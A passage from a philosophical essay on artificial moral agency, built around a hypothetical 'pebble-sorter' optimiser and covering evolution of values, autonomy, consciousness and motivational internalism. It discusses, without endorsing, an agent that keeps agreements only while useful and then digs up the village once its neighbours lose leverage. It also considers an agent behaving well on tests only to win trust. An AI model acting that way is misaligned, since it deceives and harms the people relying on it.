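In all these cases, a single agent starts with one set of values and ends up with another. Evolution works differently. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his baby does it because he cares about the baby, not to spread his genes. He cares because natural selection favoured parents who cared, since more of their children survived. Caring for children served reproduction, but parents want it for its own sake, and many people care just as much for children they have adopted.

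But none of the father's ancestors wanted to spread their genes and then came to love their children instead. His ancestors and their neighbours differed in what they wanted, and those who loved their children left more descendants. So a lineage can go from having no moral motives to having them without any member making that change, and a pebble-sorter that never has a kind thought might still have kind descendants.

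*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) describes a 2011 experiment by Clune and colleagues that reproduced part of this process. They used Avida, a program in which digital organisms, each a list of instructions, live on a grid and reproduce with random mutations. The experimenters added a possible mutation that made an organism help others with similar instructions, to its own disadvantage. Organisms with this mutation did better than both the original organisms and those that helped everyone. The experiment only showed a change in behaviour, since nothing suggests that the organisms cared about one another. This kind of helping also favours relatives, so it wouldn't benefit villagers who lived near pebble-sorters.

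A pebble-sorter that protected its goals from change would try to give its descendants exactly the same goals. If it succeeded, their goals wouldn't vary, so natural selection couldn't act on them. If the copies were slightly imperfect, though, selection could change the lineage's goals against the wishes of every member.

Competition might also force agents to give up their goals. Miller and colleagues imagine many machines that need the same scarce resources and have the same technology. Any machine that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies, and the machines can't agree to compete less. Each day they meet in random pairs to play something like a prisoner's dilemma, and they can reliably cooperate only by showing each other that they value cooperation. A machine that values paperclips and being a good partner equally will get fewer resources than one that gives paperclips only 40% of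 the weight, which will lose to one that gives them 30%, and so on, until the survivors care about almost nothing except influencing other machines.

Miller compares this to a puzzle he sets his students. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's last food and offers to free 70% of the people from the need to eat. He will choose those who have injured themselves the most. Everyone has to outdo the people around them, so nearly all either accept death or injure themselves almost fatally.

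The surviving machines would value being good partners for its own sake, but only in the forms that helped them survive. They would have no more reason than before to spare anyone who couldn't be a useful partner, and they might value revenge as highly as loyalty.

### Universal instrumental values

In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed, roughly, that people should deliberately take the things most agents would want as means and pursue them for their own sake. He called these things "universal instrumental values" and thought they would make a more objective morality than a list of things humans happen to like.

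Yudkowsky replied that nothing is useful for every possible goal, because there could always be a mind whose only goal was to avoid that thing. He accepted that most minds might want something like free energy. But driving a car, he argued, is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and much else, and anyone who turned it into a terminal value would drive even without a destination. He suspected that Roko had missed this by thinking only of attractive examples, such as creativity.

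Commenters added a more worrying example of what might be a universal instrumental value. An agent with almost any goal might benefit from destroying everyone whose goals were different. One commenter replied that agents seldom do this in nature because fighting uses a lot of resources. That gives them a reason to avoid fights that would use too many, but it doesn't make fighting wrong.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Roko relied on a standard without noticing it. The questions "How many agents would do this?" and "Is 91 prime?" both have answers that don't depend on who asks. Roko could easily see that a mind might not care about primes, but he hadn't asked why anyone should care how many agents would do something. A paperclip maximiser could know that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to want travel for its own sake.

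Roko later accepted most of this. He agreed that a preference for universal values is itself a preference, which another mind could reject. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to a pebble-sorter that guards its goals. Such a pebble-sorter already wants energy, materials and safety because they help it make heaps. If it started to want them for their own sake, it would sometimes collect gravel that it never sorted.

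### Whether moral agents have to evolve

Gudmunsen thinks artificial moral agents are more likely to evolve than to come straight from a designer. On this view, a moral agent must respond well enough to moral reasons and be responsible for its actions, which requires autonomy. A machine that applied a large database of human moral decisions to new cases might respond to moral reasons, but it would only be deferring to other people's judgement. Similarly, Gudmunsen thinks most designed machines lack autonomy because their actions trace back to their designers.

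The argument draws on two cases from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, Ann is a hard-working philosopher and her colleague Beth has many other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work harder, so he has scientists rewrite her values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as happily. Many people feel Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth isn't. Since the two now think alike, the difference must lie in how they came to have their values.

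Mele's other case is closer to design. Diana, a being who can predict the future perfectly, assembles a human zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do what she wants thirty years later. Gudmunsen considers a version in which she plans everything Ernie will ever do, and thinks Ernie isn't responsible either.

Gudmunsen explains both cases with a condition called Agentless Sources. An agent isn't autonomous in an action, and can't be responsible for it, if the action's causal source is something another agent did. The causal source is whatever the action depends on most strongly and reliably. Parents aren't usually the causal source of what their children do, because they don't choose their children's genes. Evolution and chance don't undermine autonomy, because they aren't agents. So designers might be able to produce autonomous machines by letting them evolve without controlling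 the process too closely. The experimenters in the Avida study chose both the environment and the possible mutations, so Gudmunsen doesn't count those organisms as autonomous.

Other philosophers deny that having a designer matters. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think responsibility depends on what an agent is like now, however it came to be that way. John Martin Fischer agrees with Gudmunsen that rewriting an adult's values can undermine responsibility, because the person then acts on values that aren't really their own. But he thinks someone programmed from the start can still be responsible, since they never had any other values.

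Mele also thinks Beth would lose her autonomy if her values changed because she walked through a strange electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that she would stay autonomous in that case because the field isn't an agent, but this is hard to believe. Beth has lost her old values either way, and it seems to make little difference whether a dean or an electrical field changed them. Fischer's view fits both cases better, and it gives no reason to think that a designed pebble-sorter couldn't be responsible.

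If Gudmunsen is right, the villagers who demand new values from a pebble-sorter also face a problem. The more exactly they specify the values they will trust, the stronger the case that the villagers are the causal source of its later kindness. They might get a neighbour that really cared about them but wasn't responsible for anything it did.

### Telling whether a means has become an end

Removing the payoff doesn't by itself show whether the pebble-sorter has come to care. If the villagers have no gravel left and it still brings them medicine, it apparently isn't doing so for heaps, but it might have a new terminal value or only an old routine. Psychologists use a similar method with animals. They train an animal to do something for a reward and then make the reward worthless. The animal stops if it was acting for the sake of the reward, but carries on if it was acting from habit.

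In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at a better test, which makes acting well more burdensome. In their example, a man who volunteers for a charity to impress his date will probably give up sooner than someone who wants to help if the shifts get longer or the date goes home. They say that one agent acts more morally than another if growing burdens deter it less from moral actions, provided that it still responds sensibly to burdens when nothing moral is at stake. This condition excludes agents that simply ignore burdens.

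Mao and colleagues tried the test on artificial agents in a simulated orchard with red and yellow fruit. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and could eat both colours, but it couldn't tell them apart. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit. It couldn't reach the trees, and its attempts to pick from shrubs succeeded only 30% of the time. They counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall one picked it and dropped it, and the short one ate it.

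To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, and the tall agent could eat nothing while crossing it. They trained the agents with deserts up to 15 units wide and tested them with deserts up to 20 units wide, including widths the agents had not encountered in training.

The tall agents differed in how much they disliked being better off than the short one. At each step, a tall agent's reward was

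*r* − β × max(*T* − *S*, 0),

where *r* is what it got from eating, and *T* and *S* are running totals of what the tall and short agents had recently eaten. If *T* was 10 and *S* was 2, an agent with β = 0.75 lost 6 and one with β = 0.25 lost only 2.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew wider, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent. The 0.25 agent stopped helping altogether once helping required a sacrifice.

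So the test can detect a difference in motivation that the experimenters built in, but it doesn't show that any of the agents was moral. Mao and colleagues didn't test how the agents responded to disincentives when nothing moral was at stake, and they say they can't draw conclusions about the agents' morality without that comparison. They suspect that the agents would have behaved much the same with the short agent gone. Disliking being ahead also isn't quite the same as caring about someone, since the tall agent could narrow the gap by eating less. Mao and colleagues contributed a version of the orchard to Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of test environments, so other researchers can run the missing comparison.

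Even with that comparison, the test would measure how much an agent wants to help, but not why. If a rescued quarry owner is worth 500 heaps to the pebble-sorter, it will cross any desert as long as it loses fewer than 500 heaps by doing so. The villagers would therefore first have to make sure that the rescue gained it no heaps, and then increase the number it would lose by crossing. They would also have to hide the test from the pebble-sorter, because otherwise it might cross the desert to win their trust.

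## The capacities a moral agent needs

Even if the villagers never work out why the pebble-sorter brings them medicine, they can ask whether it owes them anything and whether it would deserve blame if it dug up their valley. The answers depend on whether it is a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about which capacities a moral agent needs, partly because they mean different things by the term.

### Duty, blame and competence

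The philosopher Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as agents we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties, are accountable, and can be praised or blamed. Gary Watson defines them by skill, as agents who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. Semler noted that an agent can have some of these features without the others. A callous employer has duties to his workers and deserves blame for neglecting them, but he is hardly competent in moral matters. A bright ten-year-old may see that he treats them badly, yet nobody would hold her as strictly accountable for her own conduct as they would hold him for his.

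In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A "deontic" moral agent can act rightly or wrongly. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve blame for acting wrongly. One of her examples is Lennie, the farm worker with a mental disability in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who kills small animals and eventually a woman without meaning to. He knows, up to a point, that he has done something bad. Semler thinks that he acts wrongly but isn't responsible for it.

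A critic might say that people call a child's behaviour wrong only to teach the child, so a being that isn't responsible never really does wrong. Semler answers that people also call behaviour wrong in children they will never meet. When a girl in a made-up example punches her classmate, readers think the punch was wrong, even though they have nobody to teach.

Regan thought that beings who can't be accountable do neither right nor wrong. But if we accept Semler's distinction, a pebble-sorter that digs up the valley may have done wrong, unlike a flood, even if it doesn't deserve the blame a human digger would.

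### A low bar

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less demanding standard, which doesn't require a mind. Their agents need three features:

- Interactivity: the agent changes in response to its surroundings.
- Autonomy: it can also change without any outside prompt.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes.

An agent with these features is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether something has these features depends on how closely one looks. Someone playing against a program that learns a game sees it as adaptable, but a programmer who can read every line of its code may see only fixed rules.

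The pebble-sorter passes easily. It reacts when the villagers put up a fence, starts digging without a prompt, and changes its methods when they stop working. But natural selection seems to pass too. A population of parasites, treated as a single system, changes when its hosts become resistant, and random mutations change it even when its surroundings stay the same. It can also evolve a higher mutation rate, which changes how it evolves afterwards. Such a population can cause harm, since some parasites blind children.

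Véliz (2021) makes a similar objection to the autonomy condition in *Moral zombies*, arguing that tornadoes also operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tornado doesn't change its own rules, but they can't say that about an evolving population.

The low bar is meant to let people discuss the good and harm that machines do without first settling whether machines have minds. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, in which Floridi defends the same approach, concludes that there is a use for the idea of moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders compare such agents to Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. They think he was the source of an evil but not responsible for it.

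Semler agrees that an agent can do wrong without being responsible, but she thinks it must have a mind. A patch of ice does nothing wrong when a pedestrian slips on it, and a system doesn't seem to become capable of wrongdoing just by being more complicated than ice. Brey (2014) uses a more modest term, "moral factor", for a component of a network that has moral implications. He is writing about technology, but the term would suit the parasites better than "moral agent" does.

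### Semler's four capacities

Semler says a moral agent needs to be capable of intentional action, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She follows the standard theory of intentional action, on which an event is an action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Natural selection has no mental states, so it has none of these capacities.

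The pebble-sorter digs because it wants heaps and believes the valley contains gravel, so it seems to pass. But wanting something may not be enough. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy this or think any good will come of it. His tendency explains what he does but doesn't make it sensible. Quinn thought the man would need to believe there was something good about turning on radios, while the philosopher Declan Smithies thinks he would need to feel some desire to do it. Mogensen thinks either would be enough.

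Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters have the kind of belief Quinn asked for, because they think some heaps are correct and others aren't. A paperclip maximiser that steers towards paperclips, with no feelings and no view about whether they are worth making, is more like the man with the radios. It may not act for reasons in the way a moral agent must.

Having a moral concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that theft is wrong and that digging is useful should also be able to think that digging is wrong and that theft is useful. Semler adds that a moral agent must be able to tell moral rules from conventions, such as rules about clothes. A toddler who shares toys only so that others will play with him follows a moral rule without having the concept. A clever pebble-sorter could learn to use "wrong" as accurately as the villagers do, much as an atheist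 can learn which foods a religion forbids, and so have the concept without following the rule.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Semler illustrates the first two with a man called Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander, while a longer way would injure nobody. Aleks first has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, and then count it as a reason against the short route. The third part is control over one's decisions, so that different reasons would lead to a different choice. In Semler's example, a woman dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

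A pebble-sorter could notice that digging would kill people and that this matters morally. It is less clear whether it could count the deaths as a reason not to dig. Semler sometimes describes counting a fact as a reason as being aware that it carries weight in moral evaluation, which the pebble-sorter could do. She also describes it as letting the fact count when choosing what to do, which the pebble-sorter would do only if the deaths affected the number of heaps.

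The pebble-sorter has most difficulty with control. If the gravel were equally good and nobody would interfere, it would dig whether the valley was empty or full of people. A person who ignores moral reasons on one occasion can still have the capacity to respond to them. But the pebble-sorter's indifference is permanent, because nothing in its values could ever make people's deaths count for their own sake. Whether a being must be able to care about morality to have the capacity to respond to moral reasons needs separate treatment.

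Moral understanding goes beyond recognising reasons, because it involves seeing how they explain moral conclusions. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities that someone needs in order to understand why a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that digging up the valley would be wrong, and the explanation is that it would kill the villagers. The pebble-sorter would need to be able to:

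1. follow the explanation when a villager gives it;
2. give the explanation in its own words;
3. conclude that digging would be wrong after learning that it would kill the villagers;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as flooding a valley where shepherds live;
5. supply the right explanation after learning only that digging would be wrong;
6. supply the right explanation in the similar case.

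An intelligent pebble-sorter could do all six and then start digging.

### Knowledge, control and concern

Philosophers traditionally say that agents are responsible for an act only if they have control over it and know what they are doing. Semler's list fits this division fairly well. But some of the control she requires seems to presuppose concern for morality, or at least the capacity for such concern.

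| Requirement | What it concerns | Pebble-sorter | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Control, in a thin sense | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy without a mind | Control, in a thin sense | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptability | Control, in a thin sense | Yes | Probably |
| Intentional action | Control | Yes, if it sees heaps as worth making | No |
| Moral concepts | Knowledge | Yes, if it learns them | No |
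| Noticing what is morally relevant | Knowledge | Yes | No |
| Counting it as a reason | Knowledge, and perhaps concern | Disputed | No |
| Deciding in the light of that reason | Control and concern | Doubtful | No |
| Moral understanding | Knowledge | Yes | No |

Semler thinks deontic moral agency takes only intentional action and moral concepts, so the pebble-sorter could qualify. It would then do wrong by digging up the valley. If it can't respond to moral reasons, though, it isn't responsible, and the villagers would be mistaken to blame it. (She reaches the same verdict on psychopaths, if they know what is wrong but can't see it as a reason.)

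Kenneth Einar Himma describes a general view that is harsher on the pebble-sorter. It holds that a moral agent needs only the capacity to choose freely and knowledge of right and wrong. This knowledge means understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it to clear cases. A pebble-sorter could do all of this. Nobody drugged it or forced it to dig, so on this view it could be fully to blame if it also meets a third condition, which Himma thinks is implicit in the other two.

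### Whether a moral agent has to be conscious

Himma's account of moral agency implicitly requires consciousness. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which means being in states that feel like something from the inside. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available to its memory and reasoning, but she denies that it has to feel anything.

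Himma argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame, so it would be irrational to hold an unfeeling machine to account, however sophisticated it was. Semler replies that a machine that helped a stranger because helping was right could still deserve praise, though some kinds, such as praise meant to make it happy, would be out of place. People already blame dead Roman emperors, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma could answer that the emperors could once feel shame, but he would still have to explain why being able to feel blame is part of deserving it.

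Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. She imagines "moral zombies", which behave just like human moral agents but have no feelings. They give to charity and betray their friends without pleasure or guilt. In a simpler example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz thinks the person's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She thinks it is only following an instruction, and that having a list of "values" with a number beside each wouldn't mean it valued anything.

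Semler argues that none of her four capacities requires feeling. Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but people can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. A teacher who wants a marker pen to write on a whiteboard needn't feel a yearning, and her further wish to share her knowledge needn't feel like anything either. The argument is more convincing for the pen than for what the teacher ultimately wants. Semler allows that the chain of desires might end in some feeling of fulfilment, but she thinks that feeling needn't be part of the desire.

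The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that someone without moral emotions can't grasp what "morally wrong" means. He compares them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches, who he thinks can't fully grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that the woman surely has the concept of red, even if she is missing something. She can learn that blue calms people and find out why. An unfeeling agent could likewise know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is usually wrong, without knowing what pain feels like.

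Véliz thinks responding to moral reasons involves feeling moved by them. Semler agrees that this is often true of people, but people can also make moral decisions coolly, and sometimes have to resist their feelings to decide well. An agent that felt nothing could learn about suffering from descriptions or from the state of someone's nervous system. Semler thinks it doesn't matter how the agent gets this information, as long as it acts on it.

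Understanding is the hardest of the four to settle. Semler points out that people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee, and that people can understand why it would be wrong to hurt an octopus even though nobody knows what an octopus's pain is like. Véliz can accept both examples. She thinks moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which the people in these examples have, but she doesn't think they need to have felt every kind of pain.

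Semler admits this, and also that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being could exist is partly speculative. She reasonably asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of pain would make the difference. A pebble-sorter that had once broken its leg would know much better what it was doing to the villagers, but it would still have no reason to stop. So feeling alone wouldn't give it concern for anyone else. This doesn't refute Véliz, who could say that concern requires feeling and something more.

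Mogensen discusses two other ways consciousness might matter, neither of which depends on pain. One is based on theories that a mind is conscious when it shares information widely among its specialised parts. A mind probably has to share information in some such way to govern itself rationally. If those theories are true, a being with Semler's four capacities might be conscious even if no one tried to make it so.

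The other argument is about justified belief. Some people with brain damage report seeing nothing in part of their field of vision, yet often guess correctly where objects are in it. It seems odd to say that they have good grounds for believing an object is there. If beliefs based on perception need conscious experience to justify them, an unfeeling pebble-sorter would have no good grounds for believing that there were people in the valley. Philosophers who think a reliable method is enough to justify a belief would reject that requirement, and the pebble-sorter's methods might be more reliable than human sight.

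### Corporations

Corporations might seem to be moral agents that feel nothing. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have judgements that aren't just those of most of its members. Suppose a company will reopen a quarry only if the hillside is safe and the gravel will sell, and its three directors disagree about these conditions.

| | Is the hillside safe? | Will the gravel sell? | Should the company reopen the quarry? |
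|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would contradict itself. To avoid this, its directors might vote only on safety and sales, and let those results decide whether to reopen the quarry. The company would then reopen it even though most directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit think a group can be responsible for its actions if it can form judgements in this way, including judgements about right and wrong, and can control what is done in its name. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess add that a company can have states that work like guilt. It can treat what it did as wrong, compensate the victims and change its policies, even though it feels nothing.

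Semler leaves open whether corporations are moral agents, but notes that they contain conscious people. Corporations therefore can't show that a moral agent could exist with no consciousness anywhere in it. Unlike a pebble-sorter, a corporation also has members who can care about moral reasons and bring them into its decisions. A company's official aim may be no more moral than making heaps, but a director can object that reopening the quarry would bury somebody's house, and may persuade the others.

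### Animals

Some animals are nearly the opposite of a pebble-sorter. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) describes a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that also gave another monkey a painful shock. Most avoided using it. One monkey went without food for five days and another for twelve.

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that animals like these can be moral agents, though to a much lesser degree than most people. Many animals catch one another's emotions, so a monkey that sees another suffer feels something similar. She thinks this gives the monkey access to the fact that the suffering is bad, even if it has no concept of badness. If it can also tell when someone causes suffering on purpose, it has access to what makes the act wrong. Social animals get angry when others treat them badly, and they can adjust their behaviour when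 others are angry with them. She takes this to be a simple way of holding one another responsible.

Semler requires more of a moral agent, because she thinks an agent can't act morally without moral concepts. A lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong, since it has no concept of wrongness. Simoneau-Gilbert objects to setting any such threshold, because children don't become moral agents at a particular age. They treat hitting as worse than breaking a convention before they are three, but many treat harming outsiders as more like a breach of convention until they are about nine. If moral agency required a full grasp of universal principles, a five-year-old who looked after her classmates wouldn't be a moral agent.

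On Simoneau-Gilbert's view, a less developed agent is responsible for fewer things. It makes sense to blame a four-year-old for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled person in the street, because he can't be expected to know that this might hurt the person. On this view, the villagers could blame a dog for some things and not others, without putting it on trial.

Simoneau-Gilbert is right that moral capacities develop gradually, but it doesn't follow that having any of them makes someone a moral agent. Children also learn to read gradually, and nobody can name the day they became able to, but newborns plainly can't read. She counts newborns as moral agents of the lowest degree because they become distressed when other babies are. It seems more natural to say that they have one of the capacities from which moral agency develops.

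Unlike the pebble-sorter, the monkeys change their behaviour in response to another's pain, even when that leaves them hungry. But they couldn't follow an explanation of why giving shocks is wrong, whereas the pebble-sorter could follow it perfectly and still keep giving shocks for as long as it got pebbles.

### Whether an agent that feels nothing can be wronged

Most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. They have mostly had people in mind, and people are usually both. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out a being that is an agent but not a patient. If moral patients have to be conscious and moral agents don't, a pebble-sorter that isn't conscious might have duties to the villagers even though they had none to it.

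Mogensen thinks that others can wrong an agent even if nothing can be good or bad for it. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges well and acts on her judgements. Nobody has tampered with her values. But she has no emotions and feels no pleasure or pain. Mogensen argues that nothing can benefit or harm her, because whatever is good for someone must be able to move them emotionally, and nothing can move Artemis in that way.

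His case for Artemis's moral standing starts with duties that people owe one another for reasons other than welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the extra protein would do her good. It is just as wrong if she avoids meat for the animals' sake and not her own. The housemate has a claim to respect for her decisions, and on his view Artemis has the same claim because she also makes decisions.

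Mogensen also uses an example from the philosopher David Chalmers about "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel anything good or bad. It seems monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a treat. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to explain why. Mogensen imagines a sea creature whose only experience is one low, unchanging tone, and killing it would hardly matter. He thinks killing Vulcans is wrong because they run their own lives.

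Vulcans are conscious, however, and Mogensen is less sure about agents that aren't. Perhaps autonomy gives an agent moral standing only if it is conscious. He worries that requiring consciousness would be a kind of prejudice, since others could override an unconscious agent's decisions in the same way. But Chalmers thinks it is at least reasonable to believe that killing unconscious zombies would be permissible, even for a trivial benefit.

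The case for a pebble-sorter's autonomy is weaker than the case for Artemis's. Mogensen describes Artemis as reliably judging what she has reason to do and responding to those reasons, whereas the pebble-sorter ignores every reason that doesn't concern heaps. But he presents these conditions as sufficient for autonomy and leaves open whether they are necessary.

If the pebble-sorter did qualify as a moral agent, the villagers would owe it respect but not charity. Mogensen points out that a man who needs money for food has a claim on others that he wouldn't have if he wanted the money for his church, even if the church mattered more to him. Similarly, the villagers wouldn't have to give the pebble-sorter gravel. They could stop it from digging up their homes, but they would wrong it by knocking over its heaps for fun.

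## Whether a moral agent must care about morality

Suppose a pebble-sorter has lived beside the villagers for thirty years. It has read all their moral philosophy, and they bring it their disputes because it explains clearly who is in the right. It has kept every agreement, because keeping them has always brought it more heaps than breaking them would have. Then it finds that the best gravel lies under the village, when the villagers have nothing left to offer it or threaten it with. It explains to them why digging there would be a terrible wrong, and then starts to dig.

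This pebble-sorter seems to have moral concepts and moral understanding, two of the four capacities that Semler requires of a moral agent. It is less clear that the pebble-sorter can respond to moral reasons, because no moral reason has ever affected what it wants. Philosophers even disagree about whether it believes what it told the villagers.

### Whether it really thinks that digging is wrong

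Motivational internalists would say that an optimiser that cares only about sorting pebbles doesn't make sincere moral judgements. They hold that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it, though a stronger desire may win. R. M. Hare thought that people who seem to be exceptions are often using moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. For example, a burglar who feels no remorse may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. On this view, the pebble-sorter is also only reporting other people's opinions when it calls something wrong.

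Motivational externalists think a moral judgement motivates people only when combined with something else, usually a desire such as wanting to do what is right. They therefore see nothing incoherent in the pebble-sorter, which judges that digging is wrong but has no desire that would combine with that judgement to motivate it not to dig.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out Michael Smith's argument for internalism. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. If a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, everyone will expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this easily, because they think the motivation comes with the judgement. Smith argues that externalists must explain it by saying that good people want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks this misdescribes good people, who care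 directly about things like justice and their families. A man who looked after his sick wife only because it was the right thing to do would seem to have a fetish about morality.

Externalists reply that he could want to do what is right and also love his wife. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that someone may first help a stranger because they want to be moral, and can then go on wanting to help without that motive.

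Externalists can also point to people who lose their motivation. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to. She decides she has done enough and no longer feels any pull to continue, but she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed or insincere, and she knows what "ought" means.

Some internalists respond by weakening their view, saying that a judgement can count as moral if related judgements motivate someone, such as the woman's own earlier judgements or those of her community. On the community version, the pebble-sorter might sincerely think that digging is wrong, because it learned the word "wrong" from people who are motivated by such judgements. But it would then have to count as a member of their community, and its neighbours may no longer see it as one.

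The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites a survey about a man who smokes marijuana without guilt and doesn't mind others smoking it, but says it is wrong. Most respondents thought he didn't really believe it was wrong. They might say the same about the pebble-sorter, although a survey can only show how people use the word "believe". The two sides agree that the pebble-sorter can work out what morality requires and that this won't stop it from digging. They disagree about whether to call its state a moral belief.

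### Whether it has a reason to stop

The philosopher Bernard Williams would say that the pebble-sorter has no reason to stop digging, even if it sincerely thinks that digging is wrong. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he argues that all reasons for action are internal, meaning that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant's view that knowing an act is right is enough to give someone a reason to do it.

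Sound deliberation can lead people to want things very different from what they want now. *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley, 2017) gives the example of someone who has no wish to take up bird-watching but would find it worthwhile if they thought about what it involved. But no amount of deliberation will lead the pebble-sorter, which wants correct heaps, to care whether the villagers live, unless their lives affect the number of heaps.

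Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Other people can call him selfish and brutal, and say it would be better if he were nicer to her. But if nothing he cares about could lead him to be nicer, Williams thinks they are wrong to say he has a reason to be.

On the usual reading, Williams argues that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and that motivation requires a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) notes that many philosophers reject one or both premises. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Finlay agrees that the argument is weak on the usual readings, but thinks everyone has misread it.

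However Williams meant to argue for it, his conclusion is hard to combine with two common beliefs about morality. The encyclopedia describes the conflict using a simpler view of reasons, often named after Hume:

1. People have a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire they have.
2. If an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it.
3. Some acts are wrong whatever the person doing them wants.

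If sparing the villagers would serve none of the pebble-sorter's desires, 1 implies that the pebble-sorter has no reason to spare them, and 2 then implies that digging up their village isn't wrong. But digging it up looks like the kind of act that 3 is about.

Relativists give up 3, and so do error theorists, who think that all moral claims are false. Philippa Foot gave up 2 in a 1972 paper that compared morality with etiquette. The rule that guests should answer a formal invitation formally applies even to guests who don't care about etiquette, but it doesn't follow that those guests have a reason to obey it. The pebble-sorter could similarly do wrong without having any reason not to.

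Smith rejects claim 1. He thinks people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they knew all the facts and had resolved every conflict among their desires. He hopes that everyone would then want the same things. The philosopher Richard Joyce objects that what people would end up wanting depends on what they wanted to begin with. Joyce's point is hard to deny for the pebble-sorter, which has only one desire and so no conflicts to resolve.

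The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon also rejects 1. He thinks an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that allows it, and that this gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they want. On his view, the pebble-sorter is like someone who follows every step of a good argument and ignores the conclusion. Moral criticism applies to the pebble-sorter because it can understand and assess reasons, even if it gives these reasons no weight.

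Stephen Darwall requires a different ability, which is to recognise someone's authority to make a demand and hold oneself to it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines one person standing on another's foot. The person in pain could point out that pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone nearby to help end it. But they could also tell the other person to get off, because nobody has the right to stand there. This demand makes sense only if the other person has the ability Darwall describes. The pebble-sorter knows that the villagers claim such authority, but it treats their protests only as information that may affect the digging. So Darwall would probably say that the villagers can't hold it accountable.

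Foot's answer seems the most natural here. It lets the villagers say that digging is wrong without claiming that the pebble-sorter has made a mistake about how to get what it wants. Many people will feel that morality must have more authority over the pebble-sorter than etiquette does. But Scanlon can give it that authority only by insisting that the pebble-sorter has a reason, and nothing the pebble-sorter cares about could lead it to accept that it does.

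### What psychopaths know and can control

Psychopaths are the nearest human case to an agent that doesn't care about morality. Philosophers usually discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Real psychopaths are less clear-cut, both in what they know about morality and in how well they control themselves.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders about stories in which children broke rules, for example by hitting another child or talking in class. Most people think talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The other offenders drew this distinction, but the psychopaths tended to say both would still be wrong. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why. Blair suggested that the psychopaths were trying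 to show they had learned the rules.

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by making 109 prisoners choose which acts were moral wrongs and which only broke conventions. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately they sorted the acts, though some individual features of psychopathy did. This weakens the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other kinds, but it doesn't prove that they understand morality, since someone can sort acts correctly without knowing why hitting is wrong.

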